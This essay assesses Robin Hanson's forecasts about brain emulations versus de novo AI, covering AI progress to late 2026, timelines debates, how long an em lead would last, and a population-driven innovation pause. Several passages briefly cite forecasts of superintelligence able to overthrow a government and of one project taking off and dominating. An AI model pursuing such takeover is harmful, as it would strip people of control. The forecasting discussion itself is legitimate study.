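Another commenter, Zack Davis, recalled Hanson's more specific prediction that AI would make use of Cyc, a database of common-sense facts that people wrote by hand, well before it could make use of ordinary human writing. Large language models learned from ordinary writing first. This is relevant to McCluskey's objection because a single method made progress on many tasks without requiring mature knowledge representation.

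### The estimate against AI in late 2026

At constant speed, Cardie's subfield would by now have covered about a third of the distance to human level, and Mitchell's less than a tenth. Both figures seem too low given what current models can do. Wiblin reports in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that by July 2026 the best models often completed software tasks that would take a person 12 to 24 hours. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that in November Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Mathematics wasn't among the subfields in Hanson's survey, but the proof is hard to reconcile with the view that AI in general still has most of the distance to human level left to cover.

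In Hanson's own former area, the nearest comparison is forecasting, or putting probabilities on uncertain events. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on standard questions. It is still unclear how well they do on other kinds, such as what would follow if a given party won an election. Forecasting is only one use of the probability methods that Hanson was judging in 2012.

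AI has advanced more slowly in physical work, as Dollar's answer would suggest. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), an episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind did not expect AI to control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed until 2027. Hanson's survey was therefore a better guide to which subfields would lag than to how fast the others would advance.

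Direct forecasts have done better than Hanson feared, at least over short periods. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of actual progress. AI experts had expected slower progress, and superforecasters, people with excellent records of forecasting geopolitical questions, had been further off. Only the heads of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and only slightly. Eighteen months is a short test of a method meant to forecast over centuries, but the errors were mostly in the opposite direction from the one Hanson warned about.

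This doesn't mean that AI can already replace humans in most jobs, which is the standard Hanson set for ems. Wiblin gives several reasons why success on day-long tasks falls short of that standard. Most of the tasks are clearly specified programming problems, which suit AI because a computer can check the results. The tasks were timed using people who were new to the code, and a regular employee might need only a tenth as long. The 12-to-24-hour figure also refers to tasks at which models succeed half the time. They always complete about a third of these tasks, sometimes complete another third, and never complete the rest, so a company would still need staff to do that work.

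Even people who expect very rapid progress accept this distinction. Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, argues in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that it is "totally wrong" to think a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work, because current models lack basic abilities to learn. So Hanson could still be right that jobs are spread over many levels of difficulty. But this implies slow displacement only if machines improve at a steady exponential rate, and much of the current disagreement is about whether AI will speed up its own development.

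Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, think AI is already speeding up AI progress. Their main evidence is an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland and colleagues, who belong to a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They published quickly and warned that their modelling may contain errors. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports a similar forecast from Christiano, who sees a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within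 a year.

Erdil is more cautious. He gives a 10–20% chance that AI will start improving its own software at a runaway pace within three years, and his median date for full automation is 2040. That would be 28 years after Hanson began his survey, sooner than the 39 years implied by a 5% start and a pace that doubles every decade. Even if de novo AI took only the 180 years implied by the more optimistic end of Hanson's range, Erdil's median would be about 150 years too early.

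## What Hanson has said since the book

Hanson answered the readers who expected human-level de novo AI to follow ems within hours by calculating how long ems would keep their lead.

### How long the lead would last

Hanson agreed that ems would speed up AI research, because he expected them to speed up the whole economy, so he measured AI progress in economic doublings instead of years. Since the economy now grows mainly through innovation, he treated each doubling as a fixed amount of progress across all fields. Three centuries of AI progress, the middle of his range, is twenty doublings at fifteen years each. If ems arrive when de novo AI is halfway to human level, ten doublings remain. An em economy that doubled every month would complete them in ten months.

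Ten months, or ten doublings of the economy, would feel like at least ten centuries to a typical em. Hanson expected such an em to run fast enough to fit a career of a century or more into one doubling, so that its early training would stay useful until it retired. With a doubling every month, that means running at least 1,200 times as fast as a human.

The weakest part of this calculation is the assumption that de novo AI would be halfway there when ems arrived, which Hanson made for the sake of the example. If de novo AI had only a twentieth of the distance left, the ems' lead would last one doubling, or a month. AI's progress up to 2026 makes a short lead, or none, much easier to imagine than it was in 2016.

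Other readers thought ems would speed up AI research far more than they sped up the economy. Hanson considered an extreme case in which a researcher 100 times better than average is copied a million times, and each copy runs at a million times human speed. That is a hundred billion times the effort of a thousand average researchers today. If progress rose in proportion, three centuries of work would take a tenth of a second.

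Hanson replied that an em running a million times faster costs at least a million times as much. A million such ems would cost at least as much as a trillion ems at human speed, and the em economy would have to grow enormously to afford them. The same methods would also speed up research in most other fields, so AI would advance little relative to the rest of the economy.

Hanson also argued that extra researchers bring diminishing returns. Where economists have measured the effect, progress rises roughly with the square root of the number of researchers. Most innovation happens outside formal research, and countries that spend more on research don't grow much faster. He added that a researcher's past success is partly luck, so copies of a star researcher should be less impressive when they work on other problems.

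Of these replies, the one about cost matters most. Even if diminishing returns reduced the factor of a hundred billion to its square root, about 316,000, the imagined team would finish three centuries of work in about eight hours. Hanson's argument therefore depends on the team being unaffordable for most of the em era.

Hanson guessed that studying and experimenting on ems would less than double the speed of AI research relative to other innovation, and that other effects would cancel this out. Computer hardware was improving more slowly than before, and an em economy could grow by making more ems, without new ideas. If half its growth came that way, ten steps of innovation would take twenty doublings of the economy. At one doubling a month, that is twenty months, which fits the "year or two" he gave Klein.

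McCluskey, writing on Bayesian Investor, thought Hanson had overlooked how much smarter ems could be. He cited Garrett Jones's suggestion that 40 extra IQ points would raise a country's productivity by 50%, and presumed that intelligence matters more in AI research than in truck driving. He concluded that smarter ems could plausibly more than double the rate of AI progress, before counting gains from running researchers faster or creating test data more cheaply. He also doubted that slower hardware progress would slow software progress. Hanson's source showed the two improving at similar rates, but a third factor could have driven both.

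Even so, McCluskey thought the book would be valuable if ems dominated the world for just one subjective decade. To shorten the em era from ten subjective centuries to a decade, ems would have to speed up AI research a hundredfold relative to the rest of the economy. McCluskey's argument implies a shorter em era, but if ems only doubled or tripled the relative speed of AI research, the era would still last for centuries of subjective time.

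In 2008, Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, debated whether one project could pull far ahead of everyone else. Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that planned to improve its own tools until it could dominate most industries, and asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. Yudkowsky answered that the company would have to be doing something comparable to the invention of brains. In posts that year, Carl Shulman argued that ems could set off a sudden takeoff, since a project that had built one could copy its best researchers and have the copies improve the technology or work on de novo AI. Hanson's point about cost applies here too, because the first ems would be expensive to run.

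### Why ems might stay useful

Hanson later made a different case for ems, based on how they would compete with other software. In *How Does Brain Code Differ?* he treated the contents of a brain as code and asked where it would beat code that people write. Programmers usually write a new program from scratch for a new task. They keep it fairly separate from other code, so that a change in one place doesn't force changes elsewhere, but they spend little time organising it well. The program becomes fragile as people adapt it to new conditions, and eventually they write another.

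Brains take up space and energy, so to add an ability evolution had to grow more brain, delete something or find a more compact way to do what the brain already did. Hanson thought that eons of these changes had left brain code tangled but unusually well organised, which would explain why it is general and wears out slowly. He expected ems to do well at stable, broad tasks that depend on many other tasks, such as senior management, while written software handled the details.

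Hanson said that if his theory was right, code written by other code should be even more modular and decay faster than code written by people. He had not found data on this, but a reader pointed out that programmers rarely edit the code that tools generate from a database's structure, and instead generate it again whenever the structure changes. This fits the theory, though it concerns simple generators.

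Large language models fit the theory less well. Hanson only briefly mentioned that statistical analysis of large datasets produces "a few parts" of artificial code. A neural network trained this way is neither modular nor written from a blank file. Training packs many abilities into a fixed number of connections, a pressure similar to the one Hanson thought had made brains so capable. If that pressure does produce such capability, ems may have no special advantage over trained networks.

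In *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, published later the same year, Hanson used this theory to argue that ems could find work even in a world full of capable software. A new technology replaces an old one when its advantage is large compared with how much that advantage varies between uses. Asphalt carries far more traffic than gravel, but people still walk and build with wood. Mental work is extremely varied, so humans might keep some of it for a long time. But computer hardware keeps improving while brains do not, and this advantage might be large enough to displace humans from almost every job.

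Ems would remove that advantage, because they could run on the same hardware as other software. Hanson therefore expected them to take back many of the tasks humans had recently lost to computers, and to keep a share of the work for a long time. He thought his book would still be relevant if ems earned only 10% of world income soon after they appeared.

But sharing hardware doesn't make the costs equal, because an em needs a whole simulated brain even for a simple task, as Hanson acknowledged in *How Does Brain Code Differ?* The argument also assumes that no single system will do almost everything better than the alternatives. Hanson called it "pretty crazy" to think that one team would invent such a system, because innovation in computer science had rarely come in large jumps. But many teams could also build one gradually by improving the same kind of model, and that would be just as bad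 for ems.

Hanson has since become much more confident that the book is a useful guide. He recalled having given this at least a 5% chance (Alexander's review quotes 10%) and raised it to 80%. He offered an even-odds bet covering a period after ems become as cheap as the median human worker, in which em work earns more than some share of world income. He left that share and the length of the period blank.

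This is a bigger change than the percentages suggest. In the book's scenario, ems come before human-level de novo AI, but in the new one, computers may already do most mental work when ems arrive. If AI counts as having arrived once it is cheaper than humans for most jobs, it could come before ems and Hanson could still win his bet. The 80% is therefore not his probability that ems will come first, and it doesn't indicate when they will come.

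### Could brain research produce AI first?

Another objection to the order is that work towards emulation might lead to brain-inspired AI before the first em, as Nick Bostrom warned in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. To build an em, neuroscientists must learn how brain cells process signals and how their connections change with experience. AI designers could use some of those principles without copying anybody's brain.

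Hanson compared emulating a brain to porting a program, which someone can do without learning how the program works. This suggests that researchers could build an em without learning much that would help them design AI. He also thought it very hard to learn to write good code by inspecting another programmer's tangled code, but he was talking about ems that already exist, and an AI designer would not need to understand a whole brain. A rule for how connections strengthen might be enough to improve a learning system, even if nobody knew what any particular connection did. Researchers don't yet know those rules well enough to build an em that learns, so they could apply what they find to AI years before they can build an em. How likely that is depends on whether the rules are useful outside the brain, which nobody can judge before finding them.

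### Later statements about dates

In September 2019 AI Impacts asked Hanson whether he still roughly held his 2012 estimate of a century or more. He still thought human-level AI was at least a century away, and perhaps several, but said the chance of an early arrival depended on the kind of progress it required. If AI required one big discovery, an average wait of two centuries could mean a half-percent chance every year, including the next one. If it required many small advances, an early arrival would be much less likely, and the actual wait might be within 10% of the average.

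Hanson thought progress was more likely to come from many small innovations than from a few large ones. In any academic field, the few most cited papers receive a fairly small share of all citations. Locomotives also improved mostly through small steps. He was interested in cases where a single innovation greatly improved a system's performance, because they could change his view of intelligence. Language models are a partial example, since one method improved performance on many tasks, but they also benefited from years of smaller improvements and much more computing. Hanson also wanted someone to track the automation of American jobs as a possible measure of AI progress.

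*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a 2023 passage in which Hanson restated his position on AI risk. He expected that, if past trends continued, the economy would enter a decade-long transition to much faster growth "sometime in the next few centuries". He thought the most likely cause was artificial minds, perhaps as ems but perhaps in "more alien forms". Recent chatbots had impressed him, but he thought they were especially unlike the self-improving agents with hidden intentions that people feared.

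A few centuries is longer than the book's estimate of roughly one, and Hanson no longer named ems as the expected route. He did not say that he had changed his mind about ems, though, and he had less reason to name a route because he was writing about the risk from AI of any kind.

The notes for an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution list a discussion with Hanson about "achieving full human level AI in the next 60-90 years". The figure is more likely a deadline than a forecast of when AI will arrive, because the preceding topic in the list is a pause in innovation lasting several centuries, and Hanson had calculated that about 60 to 90 years' worth of innovation remained before the pause. As a forecast, it would be much earlier than the one he gave in 2019.

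### A race against falling population

Hanson explained the deadline in *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?* He assumed the rate of innovation is roughly proportional to the size of the world economy. Fertility is falling, so he expected population to peak in about thirty years and then decline. The economy would shrink with it, and innovation would nearly stop until well after fertility recovered, plausibly many centuries later. Cheap human-level AI or cheap ems could prevent this by replacing the missing workers, but only if people developed them in time.

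To estimate how much innovation remains, Hanson imagined an economy that grows steadily for thirty years and then shrinks forever. Its total output after the peak is finite, because each halving period adds half as much as the one before. He then calculated how long a growing economy would take to produce the same total. If the growing economy doubles every *D* years and the shrinking one halves every *H* years, it would take *D* × log₂(1 + *H*/*D*) years. Hanson set *D* at 23.9 years, the average since 1980, and chose *H* using population as a proxy for the economy.

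| Average births per woman | Years for the economy to halve | Years' worth of innovation left | Same innovation as steady growth until |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 30 | 58 | About 2082 |
| 1.48 | 60 | 73 | About 2097 |
| 1.68 | 120 | 92 | About 2116 |

These figures are years of steady growth, not calendar years. In the middle case, an invention that needs 60 such years would take about a century to arrive, because much of the work would happen in a shrinking economy. One that needs 80 would not arrive before the pause.

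Hanson thought it would be "quite a challenge" to reach human-level AI by the deadline, but gave no probability. He warned that policies to slow AI would make the deadline harder to meet. His own estimate that de novo AI will take centuries implies that it will arrive long after the deadline.

Ems might also not arrive before innovation pauses. A century from the book's publication is 2116, so ems that needed the full century would be just in time in the slowest decline and too late in the other two. Their arrival might then be delayed for centuries, until innovation restarted. The pause also weakens the growth argument for Hanson's date. That argument needs the industrial economy to keep doubling until a faster era begins, but the middle case leaves only about three doublings' worth of innovation. Besides Hanson's faster em economy, AI that did only part of human work could also keep output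 and innovation up as population fell.

One reader objected that with much better institutions, innovation could increase even if the population were a tenth as large. Hanson had noted in the post that firms and governments had long tried to promote innovation without much success. AI is a more serious difficulty for his model, because if it is already speeding up research, as METR estimates it is at Anthropic, innovation depends less on the number of people than it used to.

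The pause would slow the development of both ems and de novo AI, without favouring either. If neither arrived in time, it might take centuries to find out which comes first.

### Has Hanson changed his forecast?

Hanson does not withdraw either claim in these statements. He has loosened the date, since a transition within a few centuries could come well after the book's deadline, and the pause he forecasts could delay ems. He has also made the order matter less to his scenario by allowing that computers may do most mental work before ems arrive. But he has not said that he now expects human-level de novo AI to come first.

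He has also avoided giving new dates when he didn't need to. In a more recent discussion on his blog, a reader who found language models very useful wrote that ems were "really far out". The reader's reason was that researchers still could not reproduce how a simple worm controls its body. Hanson replied that his post had made no claim about when AI would reach human level "or when ems will be feasible".
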